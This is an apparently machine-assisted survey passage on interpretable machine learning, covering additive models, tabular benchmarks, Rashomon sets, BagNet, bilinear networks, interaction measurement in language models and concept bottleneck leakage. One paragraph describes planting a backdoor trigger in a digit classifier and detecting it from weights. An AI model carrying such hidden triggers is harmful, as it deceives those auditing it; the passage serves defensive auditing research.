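Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) introduced the design in *Neural Additive Models*. They found that ordinary small networks learn curves too smooth for data with real jumps, so they designed a unit that stores the logarithm of its slope. Raising the stored weight from 3 to 4 raises the slope from about 20 to about 55, so a small adjustment in training can produce a sharp jump. Because such units also fit noise easily, the team used dropout, penalized large values, and averaged several separately trained models.

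*NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) starts with an unrestricted network and removes its interactions during training. The network consists of layers of soft decision trees, whose splits can change gradually. At first, each tree tests a weighted mixture of all the inputs. As a setting called the temperature falls from 1 to 0, the weights shift towards a single input. Every level of a tree must use the same input, and gates pass a tree's output only to later trees that use that input too. The model is exactly additive by the time the temperature reaches 0. In the pairwise version, each tree can use two inputs, so the network learns its pairs during training and needs no separate ranking step.

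The original NAM paper compared the NAM with an additive EBM and two unrestricted models: an ordinary neural network and XGBoost, a popular program that builds boosted trees, which can combine many inputs. The table shows scores for the first two datasets, where higher is better, and errors for the other two, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Linear or logistic | NAM | EBM | XGBoost | Neural network |
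|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.844 | 0.832 |
| Card fraud | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| California house prices | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.492 |
| Credit scores | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.512 | 3.345 | 3.324 |

Agarwal and colleagues reported "little loss in prediction accuracy", which fits some of these datasets better than others. On card fraud, the differences between the last four models were no larger than the variation between test splits. On house prices, the NAM's error was 14% higher than the ordinary network's, and on credit scores it was 5% higher. The NAM and the EBM scored almost the same on all four datasets, although they learn their curves in very different ways. Chang and colleagues later found the same across four kinds of additive model. The additive form seems to limit these models' accuracy more than the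 training method does.

### Bicycle hire, one order at a time

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested models of increasing interaction order on six datasets, without tuning them to each dataset. The bicycle-hire data cover 17,379 hours in Washington, DC, with 13 inputs such as the hour, the temperature and whether it was a working day. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, roughly the typical size of an error, with large errors counting for more. The measure for the income data is AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

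| Dataset and measure | Linear | Additive EBM | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| California house prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Income, from the Adult census data (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |

When predicting bicycle hire, replacing straight lines with curves cut the error from 141.9 to 99.8 bicycles per hour, and adding terms for pairs of inputs then halved it. The pair terms closed about 85% of the gap between the additive EBM and XGBoost. But a model that can combine inputs freely is not necessarily more accurate, since a five-layer neural network had an error of 56.1, worse than the pairwise EBM.

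On the income data, by contrast, the interaction order hardly mattered once the model could fit curves. Scores varied even less on a diabetes dataset. Logistic regression, which fits no curves, scored 0.825, the additive EBM scored 0.829, and neither unrestricted model exceeded 0.824.

The strongest interaction that Chang and colleagues found in the bicycle data is between the hour and the type of day. Commuters produce peaks in the morning and late afternoon on working days, while on days off most people ride around midday. In a model from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 8 am adds 246 bicycles to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. An additive model has only one curve for the hour. If two days in three are working days, the best compromise for 8 am is about +123, which is 123 too low on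 working days and 245 too high on days off. A separate term for the type of day cannot fix this, because it shifts every hour by the same amount.

The missing interactions also distorted the curves. Chang and colleagues plotted three ordinary additive models, including the EBM, and all three showed bicycle hire rising as the temperature fell below about 11°C. The pairwise model's curve showed no such rise, and they considered it more plausible because colder weather rarely prompts people to hire bicycles. An auditor who took the additive curves as facts about cyclists would therefore be misled, even without concurvity.

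The measured loss of accuracy from limiting a model to pairwise interactions depends heavily on which unrestricted model it is compared with. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the pairwise EBM had an error of 50.1 on the bicycle data. That was about 2% more than XGBoost's 49.2, but 38% more than the 36.2 of NODE, the unrestricted network that NODE-GAM is based on.

Chang and colleagues also tested six datasets with more than 500,000 rows each. On Higgs, a particle physics dataset, the additive NODE-GAM misclassified 29.7% of cases, the pairwise version 25.7% and the unrestricted network 21.0%. Allowing pairwise interactions closed less than half of the gap, which suggests that interactions among three or more inputs matter there. On a similarly large dataset of advertising clicks, however, the pairwise models were slightly more accurate than any of the unrestricted ones.

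### What readable shapes cost

Understanding an accurate pairwise EBM can require reading many plots. The default setting in Koike's experiments allows five pairs per input, so the bicycle model could have up to 65 surfaces as well as its 13 curves. Koike's main complaint is that boosted trees and flexible networks produce surfaces with irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations, which nobody can meaningfully check against expert knowledge.

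Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), allows each pair of inputs only a single smooth hill or valley. Eight numbers describe each one: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its rotation, and its width in four directions. A BAM with 15 of these components can be drawn as 15 pictures and is defined by 120 numbers plus a constant. Training chooses each component's two inputs much as NODE-GAM does, by gradually forcing a mixture of inputs towards a single input. The result depends on the random starting point, so Koike ran the training ten times and kept the model that fitted the training data best.

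One small model predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic by adding three components to a constant. The first raises the predicted odds of survival for women in first class, the second lowers them for older passengers in third class, and the third raises them, but by less than the first, for women travelling without a spouse or siblings. For one passenger, the total is −1.92 in log-odds, or a 13% chance of survival. A reader can check each component against the historical record.

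On bicycle hire, the 15-component BAM had an error of 66.0, far better than the additive EBM's 99.8 but a third higher than the pairwise EBM's 49.4. On house prices, its error was 0.589, 27% higher than the pairwise EBM's and also worse than the additive EBM's. On the income data, it scored 0.912, only slightly better than logistic regression. BAM loses some of the accuracy gained from pairwise interactions. Koike did not test whether people find more errors in its pictures.

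Smooth shapes can also hide details an auditor would want to see. In intensive care data, Chang and colleagues found a sudden drop in predicted risk where a measure of blood oxygen equals exactly 332. The drop was an artifact of missing data. Doctors usually do not take this measurement in healthier patients, and the researchers who prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The EBM and NODE-GAM curves showed the drop, while a smooth spline blurred it into a wide dip. A BAM could show it only by using one of its components for it.

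Locally additive models are a different compromise. They replace surfaces with several curves for the same input, each for use under stated conditions. The bicycle model, for example, has one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. To build such a model, the program first trains an unrestricted one, by default XGBoost. It then looks for inputs whose effect depends on other inputs, and splits the data at thresholds that make the effect more uniform within each region. Finally, it fits a curve for each region to the original data.

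Locally additive models still contain interactions, because the default setting allows two conditions per curve, so one term can combine three inputs. In an artificial test where the effect of one input depended on the signs of two others, an additive EBM explained 48% of the variance, a pairwise EBM 71% and the locally additive model 99%. On 24 real datasets, the locally additive model was never clearly worse than an additive EBM, and it added only about eight curves. But the pairwise EBM was clearly more accurate than the locally additive model on 11 of the 24 and clearly less accurate on only one.

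Reading one curve at a time can also be misleading. In the bicycle model, temperature has one curve for the hours up to 6 am and another from 7 am. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore also switches the curves for temperature and year, and the prediction rises by 36 to 334 bicycles more than the hour's own curve shows. The plots mark such places with a dotted line. In a small study, 25 participants answered 54% of questions about the hour correctly with these plots and 34% with the curve and heat maps of a pairwise model. The researchers did not balance the order of the two formats, so practice may explain part of the difference.

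Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, avoid the loss of accuracy in another way. Their model adds a curve for each input to the output of an unrestricted transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model matches the accuracy of a black box because the transformer is itself a black box that processes all the inputs together. The curves show the separate effect of each input, but the transformer's output can outweigh them in any individual case, so the model has no limit on its interaction order and offers none of the guarantees that depend on such a limit.

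### Comparisons across many datasets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) make the broadest argument against a trade-off in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, tuning all of them extensively, in 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. A few datasets where an additive model does as well as the best alternative are enough to rule out a strict trade-off, in which a more interpretable model is always less accurate, but they don't show that an additive model will do as well on a new dataset.

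*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) covered far more data. It tested nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, and seven on 79 classification datasets, where it predicts one of two classes. EBMs ranked first in regression, but the difference in raw scores between EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, was not statistically significant. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

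These rankings held up fairly well when Billa and colleagues tested the regression models on a range of outcomes missing from the training data. That is useful to a developer who has already decided to use an interpretable model. But the study included no unrestricted model such as XGBoost, so it cannot show how much accuracy the developer loses by using an interpretable one.

In the study of locally additive models, XGBoost was more accurate than the additive EBM on 12 of 14 regression datasets but on only 5 of 10 classification datasets. One likely reason for the difference is that a classifier's decision changes only when its score crosses the cut-off, so counting wrong decisions can miss many errors in the scores.

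EBMs do worse on *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets. It ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for each loss. A method wins against another by having the lower error on a dataset. The EBM, after tuning and with several models averaged together, had a rating of 1,292. XGBoost, also tuned and averaged, had 1,446, and the leading method, a neural network called RealMLP, had 1,569. At those ratings, an EBM would beat XGBoost on about 29% of datasets and RealMLP on about 17%.

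Elo shows how often a method loses but not by how much. The benchmark also reports the percentage by which the lowest error from any method is below a given method's error, averaged over the datasets. This gap was 14.4% for the EBM, 9.1% for XGBoost and 6.4% for RealMLP. The EBM's error was therefore typically only modestly higher than XGBoost's, perhaps by 6%, even though the EBM lost most of the contests. Since an EBM's default settings include pair terms, a purely additive model would probably have done worse.

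### Tabular foundation models

Kruschel and colleagues first released their study in September 2024, and stronger models have appeared since then, notably tabular foundation models. These are large networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Given a table with known answers and some new rows, they predict the missing answers without training on that particular task. In the original *TabArena* results, a tuned version of one such model, TabPFNv2, ranked slightly below XGBoost. By May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that a successor, without tuning, beat every other kind of single model on the benchmark, including tuned and averaged ones. In September, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten were all foundation models or automated systems that combine many models.

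In November, *TabAbax* (2026) ranked 99 methods and put Kumo-Tabular first, with an Elo rating of 1,957 against 1,626 for TabPFN-3, which had led the field six months earlier. The lowest error of any method was on average 11.7% below that of TabPFN-3. Elo ratings depend on which methods take part, so these are not directly comparable with the EBM's 2025 rating. But the lowest errors on the same 51 datasets have fallen, so unless EBMs have improved just as fast, the gap is now larger than the 14.4% of 2025.

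Restricted models are more competitive on small tables. Jia and colleagues compared six models on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 inputs. An EBM with four interaction terms had an average rank of 2.26, better than XGBoost at 3.30 but behind an earlier version of TabPFN at 1.63. XGBoost may have too little data to benefit from modeling interactions without restriction, while TabPFN, a foundation model, draws on what it learned from other tables.

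The four interactions in that EBM came from the foundation model itself. Jia and colleagues fitted TabPFN to each dataset, used a post-hoc method to find which groups of up to three inputs jointly affected its predictions, and added the most frequent groups to the EBM as terms. Across a range of settings, EBMs with these interactions predicted better on average than EBMs that used the standard ranking of pairs. The final model is still a sum of terms that a person can inspect, although terms with three inputs are harder to plot than pairs. A black box can therefore help build a restricted model without taking part in its decisions, and any mistake in the post-hoc analysis affects only which terms the model contains.

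### Must an accurate simple model exist?

There is a theoretical reason to expect results like those on the income data, although they could also be luck. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. They call the collection of nearly best models the Rashomon set. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model, which would be nearly as accurate as the best one.

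*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under explicit assumptions. Suppose that every model in a large class has a simple model within a certain distance of it, and that the Rashomon set contains at least one model together with every model within that distance of it. The simple model nearest to that central model must then also be in the Rashomon set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model. If the Rashomon set contains several such groups that don't overlap, it contains at least one simple model for each.

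Noise in the data makes the set of near-best models large. Suppose that 30% of loan applicants with a certain record default, for reasons that the data do not capture. An interaction that raises the risk from 30% to 32% for some of them will change few decisions, and a lender would need thousands of records to detect it, so models with and without the interaction will look equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that complicated models overfit noisy data, so analysts who check their models on fresh data tend to move towards simpler classes, where a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. The paper proves that, for one type of linear regression, adding noise to the inputs increases this fraction.

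*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally do not occur together, provided that the world is noisy enough and the simple models can represent the complex ones sufficiently well. Additive models can fail the second condition. No additive model closely approximates exclusive-or, however noisy the data. The bicycle data are a milder case. They have many good models, but all of these must treat 8 am differently on working days and days off, so none is additive. A simple model in the Rashomon set may also contain interactions, as the three-rule list for re-arrest does.

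The first condition fails when a dataset is large and the outcome follows closely from the inputs, because a missing interaction then shows up clearly in a model's errors. It also fails when developers train a simple model to imitate an existing black box. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that a fixed function, unlike real outcomes, does not allow many different good answers, so simplicity will usually reduce accuracy. Someone who oversees a language model by fitting an additive model to its outputs therefore faces a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that someone predicting loan defaults may avoid.

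Whether a model belongs to the Rashomon set also depends on the best accuracy anyone has achieved. Rudin suggested boosted decision trees as the reference, which was a natural choice in 2018. An additive model that matched boosted trees may fall outside the set once a foundation model lowers the error by another 10%. Rudin also acknowledges that a simple, accurate model may be hard to find even where one exists.

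The claim that there is no trade-off is not literally true, since the bicycle and Higgs data show a clear one. It is a reasonable expectation for noisy tables with weak interactions, though, and a developer can test it easily. Rudin and colleagues describe a rule of thumb: train several very different algorithms on the data, and if they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. By this rule, a simple model will probably do for the income data, where scores range from 0.907 to 0.929, but may not for bicycle hire, where errors range from 40.6 to 141.9. However, developers can only compare the algorithms they have tried, so a test limited to linear models, additive models and boosted trees could miss a gap that a foundation model would reveal.

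## How far can images and text be handled with few interactions?

Additive models do well on many tables because a column such as age or temperature means something on its own. A single pixel means much less, because a bright pixel may belong to a digit, a wall or a reflection, depending on the pixels around it. An additive model has to give it the same score in every case.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recognise the ten digits in photographs of house numbers. A linear model, which adds up a weighted score for each pixel, was right 23% of the time. A model that could also multiply pairs of pixels reached 83.8%, close to the 85.7% of an ordinary network with one hidden layer. A likely reason is that a house number can be lighter or darker than its background, so whether two pixels match is a better clue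 to the digit's shape than the brightness of either pixel alone.

Pairs of pixels are enough for a simple image task like recognizing digits, but there are too many for a person to read one by one. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 523,776 pairs, and each pair has a separate weight for each of the ten digits.

### Adding up evidence from image patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) keeps the additive form but applies it to small square patches instead of single pixels. Its network, BagNet, is a variant of ResNet-50, a standard image network. An ordinary ResNet repeatedly mixes neighbouring positions until each unit depends on a large part of the image. BagNet omits most of these mixing steps, so each unit depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. It computes 2,048 features for each patch and uses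 a weighted sum of them to score every class. It then averages the scores over all patches and converts the averages into probabilities.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes.

| Model | Area within which pixels can interact | Top-5 accuracy |
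|---|---|---|
| Best earlier models based on local features | Small local features | Up to 75% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.5%, level with AlexNet (2012) |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, an ordinary deep network | Whole image | 90.1% |

BagNet-33 classifies images using 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of a 224-pixel-wide image, yet it made only about a quarter more errors than VGG-16. BagNets were slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570.

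The additive form shows exactly how much each patch contributed to a decision, which helped Brendel and Bethge find shortcuts. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It confused typewriters with handheld computers because both have keys. But the additive form does not explain why a patch received its score. Even a 9×9-pixel patch has 243 colour values, and the network that scores it can combine them without any limit on interactions.

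BagNet can't use the arrangement of distant parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge note that an image of five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle. It also couldn't determine whether a pedestrian is in front of a car or beside it, unless a single patch showed this.

ImageNet classification requires little interaction between distant parts of an image. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that preserved their local textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled images much harder. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts. BagNet's high score is thus partly due to the benchmark, and it may not carry over to tasks that depend on layout.

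In another experiment, Brendel and Bethge reduced each patch's score for a class to a yes-or-no vote. With a well-chosen threshold, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. Such a model would allow a simple proof that some predictions withstand tampering. A sticker that overlaps k patches can change at most k votes for each class, so a class that leads by more than 2k votes keeps its lead. Without the threshold, one patch with an extreme score could outweigh all the others.

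Later researchers have mostly used BagNet as a component. *This actually looks like that* (2024) uses it in a model that compares parts of an image with learned examples. In earlier models of this kind, a supposedly local match could depend on an area 427 pixels wide. BagNet restricts each match to a small patch, which makes the explanations local. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) combines a BagNet with a second network that processes the whole scan and can capture its overall layout, but the combined model no longer has BagNet's limit on interactions.

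### Words and phrases

A word has more meaning on its own than a pixel does, so additive models suit some text tasks. The simplest kind, a bag-of-words model, adds up a score for each word. It can often separate positive film reviews from negative ones, but it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Replacing each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, helps with rare words. But according to *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024), embeddings still leave out sentence structure and word order, which language models can use.

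Scoring phrases as well as words captures some interactions. A model with a separate score for "never fails" can treat it as praise, though it may miss "never once fails". The number of possible phrases also grows quickly with length. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁵ three-word sequences, and almost none of them will occur in the training data. The survey *Word Embeddings* (2019) describes this problem in early language models, which predicted the next word from a window of about three words. Neural language models replaced them and predicted better.

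*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, 2021) offers a way to predict where word-based models will fail. Sensitivity is the number of separate parts of a text that could each change the answer if altered alone. Hahn proves that simple word-based classifiers can only represent functions of limited sensitivity. Across 15 language tasks, sensitivity was higher for harder tasks than for simple text classification, and it predicted how well the word-based classifiers did. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that, for yes-or-no functions, neither sensitivity nor interaction order can grow faster than a fixed power of the other.

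Hahn suggests that large pretrained models succeed partly because a low-sensitivity classifier can extract the answer from their internal representations. If so, the interactions have moved into the computation of those representations, just as redefining the inputs can hide an exclusive-or.

### Measuring interactions in a language model

Researchers can estimate how many inputs interact in a language model's answer by masking parts of the text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaced random selections of words or sentences with a placeholder, recorded how the model's score for its original answer changed, and fitted sums of terms to these scores. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that the sums explained for each limit on how many inputs a term could combine. Cells are blank where there were too many possible terms to fit.

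| Task and length of text | Single inputs | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | | |
| Questions that combine several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | |

An additive approximation works fairly well for the sentiment of short reviews, but it misses most of the variation when the model has to combine facts from several articles.

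A text of 1,000 words has more than 166 million possible triples, so fitting them all is impractical. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, assumes that only a few terms matter. It chooses which words to delete using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each term changes sign in its own pattern across the deletions, and SPEX decodes that pattern to identify the words in the term. On reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX explained 71% of the variation with about 82 terms, while single-word scores explained 59%. It needed about 43,000 calls to the model for each review.

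*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls to the language model about tenfold. It uses the fact that when a group of words interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. In tests, removing one word from a strong interaction left a group that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model's responses to deletions and then reads the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

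These methods can help diagnose errors. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got it wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle instead of the one it was given.

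### Few interactions or small interactions?

A function is sparse if only a few of its terms are large, and low-order if each term combines only a few inputs. Neither property implies the other. Parity of ten inputs is extremely sparse because it has only one term, but that term combines all ten inputs, so the function has order 10. A pairwise model of 400 inputs has order 2 but may have 79,800 pair terms. When Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on a sparse artificial function with ten five-way interactions and no smaller ones, the method's boosted trees struggled to learn it.

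The evidence that language models use mostly small interactions also depends partly on the method. Kang and colleagues set SPEX to find interactions of up to about five inputs, so it could easily miss one that involves ten words. The hidden rule described earlier, for instance, applies only when ten conditions all hold. If each condition is the presence of a particular word, few deletion patterns keep all ten words, and the rule's effect is spread over many tiny terms. A list of the strongest terms could therefore explain nearly all the variation without revealing the rule.

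Each analysis also describes only one text and the versions of it with parts missing. Another text will have different terms, and the model's interaction order over all possible texts may be far higher. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few datasets. They compared SPEX with human judgement using lists of relevant passages, which do not record how the passages interact.

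### Why limiting each layer does not limit the model

Limiting the interactions in each layer does not keep a deep network simple, because each layer can combine the interactions formed by the one before it. Suppose the first layer multiplies inputs in pairs to produce x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. If the second layer multiplies these results, it produces x₁x₂x₃x₄, which combines four inputs. Each further layer can double that number, so L layers can combine up to 2ᴸ inputs in one term, or 1,024 for ten layers.

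Layers that have no interactions individually can create them when stacked. For example, one layer can compute the sum x₁ + x₂, and the next can square it. This gives x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², where the term 2x₁x₂ is an interaction between the two inputs.

The table shows how quickly the number of possible products grows for a network with 512 inputs. The degree of a product is the number of factors in it, counting repeats, so its interaction order can be lower than its degree but never higher.

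| Layers that multiply pairs | Highest degree | Possible products of that degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131,328 |
| 2 | 4 | About 2.9 billion |
| 3 | 8 | About 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 1,024 | More than 10⁴²² |

Trained networks do build interactions in this way. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) tested ten-layer networks that had to infer a formula from examples. When the design prevented layers from multiplying the products of earlier layers, the networks could still learn formulas that multiply pairs of inputs but failed on those that multiply triples.

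However, a network does not have to use all the interactions that its depth allows. Dooms and colleagues found that, in a three-layer model of house numbers, about 90% of the weight in each of the first two layers was on products with a constant, which are not interactions. They expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

### What bilinear layers make readable

The layers in these examples are bilinear, meaning that each layer computes many pairs of weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies the two sums in each pair. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows that a table with one weight for each pair of inputs describes each output exactly. Ordinary layers have no such table because they apply a non-linear function that can make all the inputs interact at once.

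The table is too large to read directly, but standard algebra turns it into a list of templates, known as eigenvectors. The output is found by measuring how closely the input matches each template, squaring each result, multiplying it by the template's weight and adding everything up. In a model of handwritten digits, many templates looked like pen strokes, and a handful for each digit gave almost the same accuracy as the full set. Some templates relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used these templates to design patterns that fooled the model, without needing to run it.

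Pearce and colleagues also found a readable interaction in a small language model trained on children's stories. It reverses the expected sentiment of the next word after a negation such as "not". Neither a negation nor a sentiment word has much effect alone, but their product does. They say they picked this example because it was clear. To find it, they first had to use a separate method, which depends on sample data, to identify meaningful inputs and outputs for the layer.

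Limiting interactions reduces capability only slightly. With the same training data, a small bilinear language model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a model using the type of layer common today. With the same training time, the difference almost vanished. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes larger models, with 500 million parameters, that also replaced the attention mechanism, which combines information from different words. They needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss as standard models, though the researcher's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. The small drop in capability is less surprising given how little the design rules out, since a deep bilinear network can still combine a huge number of inputs.

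Some questions about a whole bilinear network can be answered exactly even though it has too many terms to write out. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare two networks by working through their weights layer by layer. They trained a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Their measure detected the change and traced it to the class "9" without using any images containing the diamond, while comparisons on clean images missed it. But an auditor would need a trusted earlier version of the model to compare against, and the test involved only a small image model.

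### Tasks that need many inputs at once

Multi-step reasoning can require high-order interactions even when each step is simple. Suppose a text says whether Anna or Ben directed a film, and which of them was born in Chile and which in Peru. Finding the director's country of birth requires combining the two facts. Changing the director changes the answer, and so does swapping the birthplaces. This is exclusive-or again, so separate scores for the two facts are not enough.

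Each further step of this kind adds another input that can reverse the answer. A chain of ten such steps computes the parity of ten inputs, and a model limited to interactions among fewer than ten inputs can do no better than guessing. The same problem arises in computer code when each of ten lines may or may not switch a setting between on and off, because the final setting depends on all ten lines together.

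Long documents do not always require high-order interactions. A model can often identify a document's topic by adding up evidence from separate words. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX found that the strongest three-way interaction involved exactly the three sentences people marked as necessary for the answer. A contract is harder if an amendment changes a definition that a later clause depends on.

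A model can make each step simpler by writing down intermediate results. Suppose it is asked where a film's director was born. Once it has written "Anna directed the film", it only has to look up where Anna was born. But the final answer still depends on all the original facts together, just as a stack of simple layers can compute a complicated function.

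## What do concept bottlenecks reveal, and what do they cost?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts, an encoder g and a predictor f. The encoder takes an input x, such as a photograph, and computes a score for each concept in a fixed list of named concepts. The predictor computes the answer, f(g(x)), from these scores alone.

The predictor is simple, but the encoder is usually a large, unrestricted image network. An auditor can see how much "striped wing" counts towards each species of bird, but has to run tests to find out when the encoder predicts a striped wing.

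### Training and correcting the model

The idea is older than modern neural networks, which at first surpassed it in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived it with a simple method. A developer takes an ordinary network, gives one layer exactly one unit per concept, and penalises wrong concept values during training. The training data need labels for both the concepts and the answers.

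Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from images, while the predictor learns from human-supplied concept labels, and the two are connected only after training. In sequential training, the developer trains the encoder first, then the predictor on the encoder's output, so the predictor can adapt to the encoder's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, because training no longer pushes its units to match the concepts they are named after.

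A user can correct a concept's value and see the answer change. Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray as 0.5 + 1.2 × (bone spur) + 0.9 × (narrowed joint), and the encoder outputs 0.9 for the spur and 0.2 for the narrowing. The grade is 1.76. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0, the grade falls to 0.68. The correction shows how the model uses the concept, but not whether removing a real spur would help the patient.

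The first of the two main tests used 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The second used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| CBM, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
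| CBM, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| CBM, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Doctors use these ten concepts to assign the grade, which probably explains the result. On the birds, joint training added 2.4 percentage points to the error rate, and the other two methods added more than 6.

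Correcting just two concepts to their true values reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models needed corrections to several groups of attributes before they improved much. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by copying values from the dataset, and they call the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes. They had also given every bird of a species the same attribute labels, so a "corrected" attribute described the typical member of the species more than the bird in the picture.

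The bottleneck also reduced errors from one kind of shortcut, using the background to identify the bird. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint CBM misidentified 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training.

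For the X-rays, the predictor was itself a small three-layer network, which can combine the ten concepts without restriction. A plain weighted sum was about as accurate before any concepts were corrected, but corrections improved it less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

### A message in the second decimal place

A concept's value can carry information that its name does not cover, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model must distinguish two species that both have striped wings, and "striped wing" is its only concept. A yes-or-no value would be the same for both species. But the encoder outputs a probability, p, which could be 0.80 for species A and 0.81 for species B. A reader would take both values to mean "probably striped", and both would count as correct. The predictor can then compute 1,000 × (p − 0.805), which is −5 for A and +5 for B. If this score is the log-odds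 of species B, the model gives species B a probability of 0.7% for the first and 99.3% for the second.

Now suppose a user looks at a bird of species A, correctly agrees that its wing is striped, and raises the value from 0.80 to 1. The score jumps to 195, and the model changes its correct answer, species A, to species B.

Such messages can carry a lot of information. If concept scores have two decimal places, the 50 values from 0.50 to 0.99 all mean "yes", so the scores for three concepts that are all present can still distinguish 125,000 cases.

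Joint training rewards leakage directly, because leakage lowers the error in the answer. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even in an encoder that had never been trained on the final task. They asked a model whether handwritten digits were odd or even, and gave it only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then removed every four and five from the data. The correct value of both concepts was now always "no", so the predictor should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The encoder's probabilities reflected how much each digit looked like a four or a five, which helped the predictor separate odd digits from even ones.

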